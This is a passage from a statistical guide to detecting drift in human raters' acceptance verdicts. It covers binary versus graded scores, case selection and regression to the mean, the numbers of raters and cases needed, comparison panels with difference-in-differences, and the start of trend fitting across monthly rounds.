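A yes-or-no verdict discards information about how good the rater thought an answer was. Suppose raters' scores follow a normal distribution, and the analyst counts every score above the median as acceptable. If the average score rises by a small amount d, measured in standard deviations, the acceptable share rises by about 0.40d. For n scores, the standard error is 1/√n standard deviations for the average and 0.5/√n for the share, so the signal-to-noise ratio for the share is about 0.80 times that for the average.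 Information is proportional to the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so the verdicts keep 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about the shift. This means that 1,000 yes-or-no verdicts are about as informative as 640 graded scores.

This figure applies to fresh cases. With repeated cases the loss can be much greater, because a change in a score produces a flip only if it crosses the line. A rater who lowers an excellent answer from 95 to 90 out of 100 has recorded a change that the verdict "acceptable" conceals. For graded scores, the number of cases needed is

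n ≈ 7.85(s/δ)²

where δ is the shift in the average score and s is the standard deviation of the changes in individual scores. If both rounds of scores follow a normal distribution, and 20% of the cases cross the median between rounds by chance, then s is 0.618 times the spread of the scores. A 5-point shift in acceptance corresponds to a δ of 0.1257 on the same scale. The audit would need about 190 cases with the scores and 626 with the verdicts, so the cut loses about 70% of the information.

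Real scores will rarely reduce the number of cases needed by that much, because many scales have only five or seven steps and raters often crowd their scores at one end. A planner should therefore measure s in the pilot, as with the flip rate. McNemar's test does not apply to graded changes. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead, because they found that converting graded scores into yes-or-no results made their tests less effective. In a permutation test, a computer randomly swaps the baseline and later scores within each case, thousands of times, and counts how often the swapped data produce an average change as large as the real one.

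Graded scores may also shift without affecting any decision. If raters who approve everything above 50 start giving their best answers 90 instead of 80, the average score rises but the approvals stay the same. An organisation that acts on approvals should therefore keep the yes-or-no verdict as its main measure and collect the score as a more sensitive early sign. Raters should also give both in their ordinary work, because having to give a score first might change the verdict.

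## Which cases to include, and how selection can create a false shift

The cases an organisation stores affect the flip rate, and therefore the number of cases an audit needs. Close calls flip often, but they also respond most to a change of standard. Selecting cases by their baseline verdicts can also produce a shift in the next round even though no rater has changed.

### Borderline cases and the threshold model

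In a threshold model, a rater accepts a case when its perceived quality, plus noise, exceeds a standard:

accept if q + e > s

Here q is the quality that the rater typically perceives in the case, e is noise that differs each time the rater judges it, and s is the rater's standard. If the noise is normally distributed and we measure everything in units of its standard deviation, the probability of acceptance is p = Φ(q − s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As the rater becomes more lenient, s falls.

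Suppose s falls by 0.1. A case exactly at the standard, which the rater accepts half the time, becomes 4 percentage points more likely to be accepted. A case that the rater accepts 95% of the time gains only about 1 point, because its quality is 1.64 units above the standard and noise rarely leads the rater to reject it.

The borderline case is also noisier, since two verdicts on it differ half the time, compared with 9.5% of the time for the clearer case. The information per verdict, which reflects both effects, is the squared change in p per unit of movement in the standard, divided by the variance of one verdict. This is φ(q − s)²/[p(1 − p)], where φ is the height of the normal curve. It comes to 0.399²/0.25 = 0.637 for the borderline case and 0.103²/0.0475 = 0.224 for the clearer one, so an audit needs about 2.8 of the clearer cases to replace one borderline case.

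| Chance of acceptance | Gain if the standard falls by 0.1 | Flips between rounds | Cases needed to replace one at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 points | 50% | 1.0 |
| 70% | 3.5 points | 42% | 1.1 |
| 80% | 2.8 points | 32% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 points | 18% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 1.0 point | 9.5% | 2.8 |
| 99% | 0.3 points | 2% | 8.9 |

The values for cases below 50% mirror these. An organisation does not need cases at exactly 50%, since any case between 30% and 70% carries at least 90% of the maximum information.

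The 400 cases in the running example, with 60% acceptance and 20% flips, must include many clear cases as well as close calls. If case quality is normally distributed, a 5-point rise in acceptance corresponds to a fall of about 0.29 in the standard. The same fall would raise acceptance by 11.5 points on cases that are accepted half the time. One rater would need about 294 of those cases to detect the fall, compared with 626 from the example's mix.

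The target shift has to change with the mix of cases in the audit. A 3-point shift on the ordinary mix corresponds to about 7 points on borderline cases. An organisation that kept its 3-point target for a borderline set would run a much larger audit than it needs. If it reported a 7-point shift on borderline cases without explanation, it would exaggerate the effect on daily work.

Raters can split evenly on a case that none of them finds borderline. If 12 raters divide six to six, the six lenient raters may accept the case every time they see it, while the six severe ones always reject it. A small change in any rater's standard would then change none of the 12 verdicts. Repeated verdicts from the same rater, for example in a pilot, show which cases that rater finds borderline.

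An experiment with approve-or-reject verdicts fits the model. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 84 students to act as members of a research ethics board and judge 240 short proposals. The researchers had used separate raters' scores to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually cause it. For half the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% during the session. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while students who saw a constant mix rejected them as often at the end as at the start.

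The experiment also shows that the mix of cases can move a standard. In a version with coloured dots, neither instructions to be consistent nor payment for consistency prevented the change. The direction of the change is hard to predict. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people typically report fewer targets when targets are rare, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found, and feedback after each answer can affect the direction. An audit set full of borderline or flawed answers could therefore shift the raters' standard during the audit. The organisation should keep the mix the same in every round and shuffle the order, so that this influence is about as strong at baseline as in later rounds.

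### Reasons to keep some clear cases

Clear cases are of little use for detecting a small change in a rater's standard, but a changed verdict on a clear case may be rarer and more serious. A rater who becomes slightly more lenient about vague medical advice does limited damage, while one who starts approving a plainly dangerous drug dose may do a great deal.

In the threshold model, acceptance of clearly unacceptable answers rises from 1% to 3% only if the standard falls by 0.45, which would also raise acceptance of borderline cases from 50% to 67%. If verdicts on borderline cases have barely changed, inattention or a misunderstood rule is a more likely explanation for the rise than a lower standard.

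Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 771 independent pairs of verdicts, compared with 3,923 for a 2-point shift at a 20% flip rate. Clear cases are therefore good for detecting a shift of a given number of percentage points, though they are poor for detecting a given change in the standard.

Some evidence suggests that shifts can reach beyond close calls. Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024), in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, adapted the ethics experiment for 138 students, who decided whether short statements described mental illness. As clear descriptions of illness became rarer, students applied the label more readily to both ambiguous and clear descriptions. The effect was small and only just significant (p = 0.02), so it justifies little more than caution.

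A reasonable split of the 400 cases would be 280 borderline and 120 clear, with half the clear cases plainly acceptable and half plainly unacceptable, in similar proportions for every case type. With one rater, the 280 borderline cases alone would be enough to detect a fall of 0.30 in the standard, whereas 400 cases in the ordinary mix would be enough to detect a fall of 0.37. The analyst should report the borderline and clear cases separately. An expert panel could supply the clear cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (Center for Assessment, 2020) describes how testing programmes already mix expert-scored answers into raters' ordinary work to check the raters' accuracy.

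### Regression to the mean

Suppose an organisation fears growing leniency and stores only cases that a rater rejected at baseline. The rater in the running example rejected 160 of 400 cases, and 40 of those 160 flipped to acceptable in the next round although the rater's standard had not changed. On the selected cases, acceptance would rise from 0% to 25%. Every flip is towards acceptable because every selected case started as a rejection, so McNemar's test gives 40²/40 = 40, far above the alarm threshold of 3.84.

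The rater has not changed. Some of the 160 cases were good enough to pass on most days but were rejected at baseline because of noise. The noise differs in the next round, so many of them pass. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) traces the idea to Francis Galton's work of 1886.

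The size of the false shift is easy to calculate. If chance flips a share f of all verdicts, evenly in both directions, and the rater accepts a share P of all cases, then later acceptance among the rejected cases is

f / [2(1 − P)]

With f at 20% and P at 60%, that is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. At a flip rate of 10%, it would be 12.5%. *Regression to the mean* (2005) likewise explains that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only a group they selected on its first measurement.

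Selecting equal numbers of accepted and rejected cases does not prevent a false shift. Suppose the organisation draws 200 of each from a larger pool in which the rater behaves as before. A quarter of the rejected cases, 50, flip to acceptable, and a sixth of the accepted ones, about 33, flip the other way. Acceptance appears to rise from 50% to 54%, part of the way back to the pool's 60%. McNemar's test would raise a false alarm in about 44% of such audits instead of 5%. With 1,000 cases, it would do so in about 85%, because a larger sample measures the false shift more precisely.

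A similar problem arose with ImageNet-v2, a set of images that researchers collected to replicate ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it, even though the researchers had controlled for how often people judged that an image matched its label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that noise in those judgments had biased the comparison. After they measured the judgments again and corrected for the bias, only an estimated 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

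### The ETS rescoring study

Examination boards face this risk whenever they choose old answers for rescoring by their first score. In December 2025, Donoghue and Sgammato published a study of it at the US testing organisation ETS. They compared three ways to select answers:

- A balanced design takes equal numbers from every score category.
- A proportional design takes each score as often as it occurred on the first occasion.
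- A mixed design selects half the answers in each of these ways.

NAEP uses a mixed design, partly to get enough answers with rare scores to diagnose problems in how raters apply the scoring guide.

An example from the study shows how selection alone can determine the result. Each row below describes 100 answers with a first score of 1 or 2. Whatever the first score, half the answers later receive a 1 and half a 2.

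| First score 1 | First score 2 | Moved from 1 to 2 | Moved from 2 to 1 | First average | Later average | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 90 | 5 | 45 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 6.83 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 1.2 | 1.5 | −4.66 |

The last column gives the paired t-statistic, which is the average change (first score minus later score) divided by its standard error. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant. In all three rows, an answer with a given first score has the same chance of each later score. But in the row with 90 high scores, 45 answers fall and only five rise, so the average drops by 0.4 and an analyst would conclude that the raters had become more severe. In the row with 80 low scores, the average rises by 0.3 and the raters seem more lenient.

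This example is extreme because the later scores bear no relation to the first ones. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) gives a more realistic example, with scores of 0 and 1. An answer that first received a 1 receives it again 90% of the time, and an answer that first received a 0 gets a 1 on the second scoring 40% of the time. If 80% of the selected answers first received a 1, as in the full pool, the share of 1s on the second scoring is also 80%. If the selection raises the first share to 90%, the second is 85%, and if it lowers the first to 70%, the second is 75%. These false shifts of 5 points are as large as the real ones that many audits aim to detect.

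Selection can hide a real shift in the same way. If the overseer became stricter and this lowered later acceptance by 5 points, the drop would cancel the false rise in the sample that starts at 70%, and the audit would show no change.

Agreement statistics have the same problem. In the sample that starts at 90%, raw agreement rises from 84% to 87% while Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, falls from 0.50 to 0.41, even though the scoring has not changed. McClellan and colleagues warn that such a fall could lead to costly and needless retraining.

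Donoghue and Sgammato ran a simulation to find out how often paired tests go wrong. Every simulated answer had a fixed quality, and its score depended on that quality, a standard and chance, much as in the threshold model. They varied the standard on the first occasion, how far it later moved, how consistent the scoring was on both occasions, the number of answers (50 to 1,000), the scoring model and number of score categories (two to five), and the selection design. They simulated each of the 78,750 combinations 1,000 times. In 3,150 of these combinations, nothing changed between the two occasions, so any shift a test detected was a false alarm.

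The paired t-test kept its false-alarm rate under control when selection was proportional, but the rate was "grossly inflated" when selection was balanced. The mixed design fell in between, though its rate was generally too high as well. The exception was when the score categories were equally common to begin with, because equal numbers are then also proportional. Two other paired methods failed in the same way: Cliff's d, which uses only the order of the scores, and Stuart's Q, which extends McNemar's test to more than two categories.

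### Conditional analysis

Donoghue and Sgammato's solution is to compare only answers with the same first score. This needs a second score from the first occasion, which many testing programmes already collect to check agreement between raters. For answers that first received a 1, for example, these second scores show how far scores move by chance and regression alone. The analyst compares them with the later scores of the rescored answers that also first received a 1, repeats this for every other first score, and combines the differences into one test. The most powerful version weighted each difference by how common that first score had been.

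The weighted test raised false alarms about 2% of the time under all three designs, below the nominal 5%, which suggests that a less cautious version could detect more. The weighted test detected real changes in 79% of simulations on average, but most of those changes were large. The smallest nonzero change in the standard was half a standard deviation of answer quality. On a yes-or-no score, that would shift acceptance by roughly 9 to 17 points, so power against a 5-point shift would be lower.

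Suppose an organisation has chosen 200 accepted and 200 rejected cases for its audit. In the baseline month, the rater also judged 400 other cases twice, a few days apart, accepting 200 and rejecting 200 the first time.

| First verdict | Accepted on second look at baseline | Accepted in the later round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable (200 cases) | 50, or 25% | 62, or 31% | 6 points |
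| Acceptable (200 cases) | 167, or 83.5% | 175, or 87.5% | 4 points |

A paired comparison of first and later verdicts on the audit cases would show acceptances rising from 200 to 237, a shift of 9 points (p < 0.001). The conditional analysis weights the two differences by the pool's shares of rejected and accepted cases, 40% and 60%. It estimates a shift of 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is not significant (p = 0.08). About half of the apparent shift was regression to the mean, and the rest could be chance.

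### Which remedy to use

The best remedy is to select cases using one set of verdicts and use a second set as the baseline. Scientifically Sound's *More on regression to the mean* (2018) recommends collecting the two sets on different occasions. In the running example, the rater would judge the 160 rejected cases again before the audit begins and accept about 40 of them (25%). If nothing changes, the rater will also accept about 40 in the later round, so the comparison will show little or no shift. The organisation can still choose as many borderline or rejected cases as it likes.

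It must not prune the set after seeing the second verdicts, because that would bring the problem back. Borderline cases need the same care, because a pool with more good answers than bad also contains more good answers that looked borderline through bad luck, and these will tend to get better verdicts the second time. Alternatively, a separate panel can choose the cases, as in the ethics experiment. The audit's own raters then supply only the baseline and later verdicts, so their noise doesn't affect which cases are selected.

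If a second set of verdicts is too expensive, the organisation can sample in proportion to the first verdicts or at random from the pool. The Center for Assessment describes adjusting for drift this way, with new raters rescoring a representative sample. The drawback is that the sample will contain few of the rarer verdicts. If raters reject 5% of answers, a proportional sample of 400 contains only 20 rejected answers.

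An organisation that has already drawn a balanced sample might restore the original proportions by weighting the cases. In the earlier example with 200 accepted and 200 rejected cases, weights of 60% and 40% make the flips equal to 10 percentage points in each direction, which removes the false shift. But Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, caution that reweighting corrects the expected result but the usual significance tests may still be wrong.

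Conditional analysis can correct for selection when cases have already been chosen by score. It usually needs more verdicts than a paired comparison because it compares separate groups of cases. It also needs second verdicts from the baseline period, which nobody can collect once the raters' standards may have changed, so even an organisation that plans to sample in proportion should have some cases judged twice at the start.

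## How many raters are needed, and what a comparison panel costs

With one rater and 400 cases, the minimum detectable shift is about 6.3 points. For twelve raters, it is larger than the 1.8 points that the same formula gives for their 4,800 pairs of verdicts, because the formula treats 12 people who each judge 400 cases like 4,800 people who each judge one. If one rater has become 10 points more lenient since the baseline, the change affects all 400 of that rater's cases. Having that rater judge more cases would make the estimate of this change more precise but would not show how other people have changed.

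Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often tests that don't account for this find a difference where none exists. They fitted a statistical model to people's ratings of computer-written summaries and used it to simulate studies in which all the summarising systems were equally good. Each study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary. When the same three people supplied all the ratings, tests meant to give false alarms in 5% of studies gave them in about 40%. With 60 people, the rate was still about 3 percentage points above 5%.

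An analyst can avoid the error by calculating each rater's net shift and testing those 12 numbers. Suppose the shifts in percentage points are +14, +11, +9, +8, +6, +5, +3, +2, 0, −2, −4 and −4. They average +4.0 with a standard deviation of 5.9, so the standard error is 5.9/√12, or 1.7 points. A one-sample t-test gives p = 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 7.7 points. McNemar's test on all 4,800 pairs, with 576 flips towards acceptable and 384 the other way, gives a p-value below one in a billion, which greatly overstates the evidence that something is making raters in general more lenient.

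### Four sources of error

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, give variance formulas for experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of items, such as words or faces. In an audit, the people are raters, the items are cases and the two conditions are the two rounds. If R raters judge the same n cases in both rounds, and we add round effects, which their model leaves out, the variance of the measured shift is approximately

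A²/R + C²/n + f/(Rn) + 2U²

A is the standard deviation of the raters' individual changes. C is the standard deviation of the changes on individual cases, averaged over raters, which is large if raters have become more lenient on some cases and stricter on others. The flip rate f represents the leftover noise in single verdicts. U is the standard deviation of the round effect, and U² counts twice because the shift compares two rounds.

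More raters reduce the first part, more cases reduce the second, and both reduce the third. Neither reduces the round effects, since a news story can move all verdicts in a month together. These shared movements can be a large part of the error. For Chatbot Arena, Chen and colleagues calculated a standard error of 0.07 points without allowing for them and 0.18 points after allowing for them.

The table applies the formula to 12 raters and 400 cases. Apart from the flip rate, the sizes are assumptions that an organisation should replace with its own measurements.

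| Source of error | Assumed size | Divided by | Variance (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' individual changes | A = 6 points | 12 raters | 3.00 |
| Differences between cases | C = 10 points | 400 cases | 0.25 |
| Leftover noise | f = 20% | 4,800 pairs | 0.42 |
| Round effects | U = 1 point | nothing | 2.00 |

If we assume for now that there are no round effects and that the conclusion concerns only these 400 cases, the remaining variance is 3.42, the standard error is 1.85 points and the minimum detectable shift is 2.80 × 1.85, or 5.2 points. The 4,800 pairs are then about as informative as 585 independent pairs. The raters' individual changes account for less than 2% of the variance of a single pair's score but almost 90% of the variance of the average, because each rater's change affects all 400 cases.

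With 12 raters, the minimum detectable shift is about 5.7 points rather than 5.2. The lower figure uses the usual multiplier of 2.80, which assumes a known standard error, but 12 raters provide only a rough estimate of it. The t-test accounts for this uncertainty. For simplicity, the other figures in this section keep the multiplier of 2.80.

*Precise Asymptotics for Linear Mixed Models with Crossed Random Effects* (Jiang, Wand and Ghosh, 2025) proves a general result behind this pattern. If an effect varies between people and between items, the variance of its estimate is mainly one term divided by the number of people plus another divided by the number of items. The variance falls with the total number of observations only if the effect is the same for every person and every item. The proof covers normally distributed scores, not yes-or-no verdicts, but the same reasoning applies to averages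 of verdicts. The naive 1.8 points would therefore be correct only if all raters changed by the same amount.

### When a part drops out

The case part drops out when the conclusion concerns only the stored cases. If an organisation wants to know whether its raters judge these 400 answers differently from last year, it has examined every case the question covers, so differences between cases add no sampling error. If it wants to draw a conclusion about daily work, the 400 cases are a sample and the case part stays. With C at 10 points, including the case part raises the minimum detectable shift only from 5.2 to 5.4 points with 400 cases, but from 7.0 to 8.1 points with 50.

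The rater part could in principle drop out in the same way if the organisation asks only whether these 12 people have changed on average. The average of their 12 real changes is then the answer it wants, so lasting differences between those changes are not errors. But some of the variation will be temporary. A rater who slept badly before the later round may seem to have become more severe, and comparing two rounds cannot separate this from a lasting change.

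Most organisations also want to know whether something in the work is pushing raters in one direction, because it would affect future hires too. If twelve raters' standards drifted independently, their average could easily move 2 points from baseline. An analyst who used the naive standard error of 0.65 points would report a shift in about half of such audits. It is therefore safer to include variation between raters in the standard error and to describe the result as evidence about raters like these.

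Round effects can be left out of the calculation only if nothing temporary influences all the raters at once. If U is 1 point, round effects raise the minimum detectable shift for the 400 cases from 5.2 to 6.5 points. An analyst who wrongly left them out would raise false alarms about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The analyst can't estimate U from two rounds alone, and so has to estimate it from further rounds or use a comparison panel.

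### Why more cases cannot replace raters

With A at 6 points and no round effects, 12 raters could not detect shifts much smaller than 5 points, however many cases they judged. The table gives minimum detectable shifts in percentage points.

| Raters | 100 cases | 400 cases | 1,600 cases | Unlimited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 24 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
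| 36 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 48 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The number of raters needed to detect a shift d is at least (2.80 × A/d)². For a 3-point shift, an organisation needs at least about 32 raters, however many cases each one judges, and 36 if each judges 400. The 12 raters in the running example would detect a 3-point shift in about 37% of audits, and unlimited cases would raise that only to 41%.

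Judd and colleagues describe the same limit on power when items, rather than participants, are scarce. Psychologists often recruit many participants and show them few items. A review they cite found that studies in one field averaged 80 participants but only 12 items. In one of their examples, each item appears in only one of two conditions, and the items account for 30% of the variance in responses. By their formula, a study with 8 items could have at most roughly 20% power to detect a medium-sized effect, even with unlimited participants. With 32 items, the limit would be roughly 70%. They write that many researchers assume enough participants will always give adequate power. An audit with 400 cases and 12 raters has the opposite imbalance, so the number of raters limits its power.

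They recommend adding to the smaller sample when the two samples are very unequal in size and vary by similar amounts. In the audit, 4,800 verdicts per round can detect a shift of 5.2 points if 12 raters judge 400 cases each, or 3.0 points if 48 raters judge 100 each. The organisation could split the 48 raters into four groups of 12 and give each group a different quarter of the 400 cases. For a conclusion about daily work, with C at 10 points, this would lower the minimum detectable shift from 4.1 points to 3.3. Each rater must still see the same cases in both rounds.

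Recruiting and training raters costs money too. If adding a rater costs as much as K pairs of verdicts, the most efficient number of cases per rater is

√(Kf/A²)

Suppose K is 500. With f at 0.20 and A at 0.06, the best number of cases per rater is about 167. The budget for 12 raters with 400 cases each would then pay for 16 raters with 167 each, which would lower the smallest detectable shift from 5.2 points to 4.9. This gain is small, so an organisation that already has 12 trained raters and 400 cases has little reason to reorganise for cost alone. It would need a larger budget to detect a shift of 3 points.

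Judd and colleagues provide an online power calculator that can be used to explore other designs. It codes the two conditions as +1 and −1, so a rater's change between rounds is twice the rater's slope in the model. If the raters' changes have a standard deviation of 6 points, their slopes have a standard deviation of 3, and the value to enter is the square of that, 9. Entering 36, the square of 6, would make the rater part of the variance four times too large.

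### Measuring and reducing differences between raters

The minimum detectable shift depends heavily on A. With 12 raters and 400 cases, it is 3.0 points if A is 3 and 8.3 points if A is 10. A planner should calculate the power for several values of A and then measure A in the first audit rounds. A short pilot with repeat ratings a few days apart shows how much raters vary from day to day but misses changes that take months.

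To estimate A, the analyst subtracts the variance due to leftover noise, f/n, from the variance of the raters' net shifts and takes the square root. With 400 cases and 20% flips, f/n is 5 squared points. If the net shifts have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, A is √(41 − 5), or 6. With twelve raters, the 95% interval for this estimate is roughly 4 to 11 points, so an organisation with 400 cases could need from about 18 to 100 raters to detect a 3-point shift. It should pool estimates from several pairs of rounds before it hires dozens of people.

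It may be cheaper to reduce A. Suppose each rater's severity varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 points, and each rater judges all 400 cases in one day. Comparing two such days contributes 2 × 16 = 32 of the 36 squared points in A², leaving only 4 for lasting differences in how much raters change. If raters spread each round over four days and their severity varies independently across those days, the daily part falls to 8 and A falls to 3.5 points. The same 12 raters, giving 4,800 verdicts per round as before, could then detect a shift of 3.3 points instead of 5.2.

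These numbers are hypothetical, but severity did differ between scoring days in Congdon and McQueen's examination study. Different raters should also work on different days where possible, so that one day's events do not affect the whole panel. This will not remove influences that last a week or month.

### Earlier advice on raters per item

Evaluations of AI systems long used three human raters per output. Card and colleagues found that 57% of the experiments they reviewed from a 2019 language-processing conference collected three ratings per item. Assuming typical variation, they calculated that a study with three raters and 100 items had adequate power only for differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. They also warned that simulations that treat all raters as identical might overestimate power.

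Steen and Markert argued for fewer ratings per summary. In their studies, when the total number of ratings was fixed, comparisons between systems were more reliable with one rating per summary than with several, because the study then covered more documents. They also pointed out that "three ratings per summary" doesn't specify how many people gave the ratings. For 100 summaries, it could mean three people or 300. Only 26 of the 95 studies they surveyed described this in full.

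Later work favoured more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated comparisons of two models and found that even 5 to 10 responses per item were too few for many common measures. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, advised that reliable comparisons often need more than 10 raters per item, though about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters. They recommended more items to check whether a model matches the majority verdict, and more raters per item to capture the range of opinion. Homan and colleagues did not track which rater gave each rating, so their simulations could not measure the effect of one person's habits across many items.

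In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of ratings that gave a significant difference between two simulated models. They created both models by repeatedly resampling real ratings, and altered a share of one model's responses at random. In one dataset, comments had been rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same raters judging the whole batch. 500 ratings were enough to find a difference in accuracy when the resampling ignored these batches, but the smallest sufficient number rose to 2,500 when it kept each batch and its raters together.

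For other measures on these comments, the increase was between two and five times. The budgets tested rose in large steps (250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500), so the true increase for accuracy could be anywhere between two and ten times. In a harder comparison on a set of chatbot conversations, one measure needed ten times as many ratings, and some others never reached significance, even with 50,000 ratings.

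The running example shows a similar increase. Detecting a 3-point shift would take 1,742 pairs if they were independent, but 36 raters with 400 cases each supply 14,400, more than eight times as many. The two increases have different causes, however. All the earlier work compares models, and when the same people judge two models in the same month, a general rise in leniency raises both scores and largely cancels out. In an audit, that rise is the shift the organisation wants to measure. The power to detect a shift shared by all raters depends mainly on the total number of raters, so a rule about raters per item is a poor guide for an audit. "Ten raters per item" could mean that ten people judge everything or that hundreds judge a few cases each.

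### When raters leave

Few organisations keep the same 12 raters for a year. If some leave, the analyst can follow only those who stay, which measures how individuals have changed. The alternative is to compare the whole panel before and after, which measures how the organisation's verdicts have changed, whether through individual change or hiring.

Suppose four of the 12 raters leave and four new ones join. The eight who stay now accept 1 percentage point more of the fixed cases than they did before, and the newcomers accept 10 points more than the people they replaced. The panel's acceptance rate on those cases rises by (8 × 1 + 4 × 10)/12, or 4 points. An organisation that tracked only the eight would miss most of this rise, and one that tracked only the panel's total might retrain everyone when it should train the newcomers.

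Replacing raters between rounds also adds noise, because lasting differences in severity no longer cancel as they do when the same people judge both rounds. The formulas of Judd and colleagues account for this by adding the variance of the raters' average responses to the variance of their changes.

Suppose that in any one round the raters' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that A is still 6. The minimum detectable shifts, with 400 cases and no round effects, are then:

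| Comparison | Minimum detectable shift |
|---|---|
| Same 12 raters in both rounds | 5.2 points |
| Only the eight who stayed | 6.3 points |
| Whole panel, with four of 12 replaced | 7.9 points |
| Whole panel, with all 12 replaced | 11.6 points |

For individual change, the analyst should therefore use the eight who stayed, even though this discards a third of the baseline verdicts. These eight may not represent the original panel. If raters who become tired and harsher tend to resign, those who stay will show less drift than the work causes. The analyst can check whether the leavers' last verdicts had already begun to shift.

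New raters should judge the fixed cases as soon as they finish training, which gives each of them a personal baseline for later rounds. If possible, they should do so in the same round as the raters they are replacing, so that any difference between the groups comes from the people and not from a round effect. Newcomers also cannot remember the cases from earlier rounds. If experienced raters drift on the fixed set but successive groups of equally trained newcomers do not, possible causes include familiarity with the cases and the experienced raters' longer exposure to the work.

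### A comparison panel

Suppose the organisation suspects that reviewing flattering AI answers every day makes its raters more lenient. The 12 daily reviewers accept 60% of the fixed cases at baseline and 66% six months later. In the meantime, the screen layout has changed and several newspapers have praised AI systems, so the rise may have nothing to do with the reviewing.

A concurrent comparison panel can help separate these influences. It consists of similar people who judge the fixed cases in the same rounds and on the same screens, but do not do the daily reviewing.

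| | Baseline | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reviewers | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Comparison panel | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

Subtracting one panel's change from the other's gives the difference-in-differences, which is 4 points here. The subtraction cancels anything that moved both panels equally, including the new layout, the news and any effect of judging the same cases repeatedly.

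Subtracting a comparison panel's change raises the standard error by a factor of √2, from 1.85 to 2.61 points, because the two panels' changes are independent and their variances, 3.42 squared points each, add. The minimum detectable shift rises from 5.2 to 7.3 points. The 4-point difference in the example is about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so it is not significant.

To restore the original precision, each panel must be twice as large. With two panels, the organisation needs four times as many raters in total and, if each rater judges the same cases, four times as many verdicts. Detecting a 3-point difference would take 72 raters in each panel.

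| Design | Raters in total | Cases each | Verdicts per round | Minimum detectable shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 12 | 400 | 4,800 | 5.2 points |
| Two panels of 12 | 24 | 400 | 9,600 | 7.3 points |
| Two panels of 24 | 48 | 400 | 19,200 | 5.2 points |
| Two panels of 33 | 66 | 100 | 6,600 | 5.2 points |
| Two panels of 72 | 144 | 400 | 57,600 | 3.0 points |

The two panels of 33 avoid the fourfold increase in verdicts. Because most of the error comes from differences between raters, an organisation can recruit more people and ask each to judge fewer cases. This design needs only about 40% more verdicts than a single panel, but five and a half times as many raters. It suits an organisation that can hire people for an afternoon, provided that they resemble the daily reviewers.

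Making only the comparison panel larger is less effective. With 12 daily reviewers and 24 comparison raters, the minimum detectable shift is 6.3 points. Adding more comparison raters cannot lower it below 5.2 points, because the daily reviewers' variance remains.

A second panel improves precision only if the round effects are large enough. Suppose the organisation can afford 24 raters with 400 cases each, and all of them could be daily reviewers. A single panel of 24 has a variance of 1.71 + 2U², where U is the size of the round effects, while two panels of 12 have a variance of 6.83. The two panels are therefore more precise only if U exceeds 1.6 points. If U is 3 points, the smallest shift the single panel could detect is about 12.4 points, compared with 7.3 for the two panels. To choose the single panel for its precision, the organisation has to know that U is small. Two panels keep the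 false-alarm rate correct without an estimate of U, as long as the round effects are the same in both.

The comparison is valid only if both panels would have changed equally without the daily reviewing. Random assignment is the best way to make this plausible. The organisation could train 24 people together, draw lots to decide who does the daily reviewing, and give the others different work. If it instead compares its employees with students recruited online, a news story might affect the two groups differently, and that difference would bias the result.

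The two panels should also start with similar acceptance rates. Lowering a standard raises acceptance most on borderline cases, so a severe panel and a lenient panel could show different changes in percentage points even if their standards fell equally. If the comparison raters discuss cases with the daily reviewers, they may pick up some of the reviewers' new leniency, which would make the measured difference between the panels too small.

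Subtracting the comparison panel's change also removes any real drift that both panels share. If using chatbots at home has made the daily reviewers 5 points more lenient and the comparison raters 4 points more lenient, the difference-in-differences is only 1 point. Daily reviewing explains little of the change, but the organisation's verdicts have moved by 5 points. The organisation should report the reviewers' own change alongside the difference, because the reviewers may need retraining even if daily reviewing didn't cause the change.

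## How many rounds are needed to see a slow trend

Comparing two rounds leaves out the data from any rounds between them. An organisation that audits every month can use all its rounds, which helps most when standards change too slowly for the difference to show between neighbouring rounds. The usual method is to plot the acceptance rate on the fixed cases against time, fit a straight line and test whether its slope differs from zero.

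### Fitting a line through the rounds

Suppose six monthly rounds give acceptance rates of 60, 62, 59, 63, 62 and 64%. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line, weights each round by its distance from the middle of the audit:

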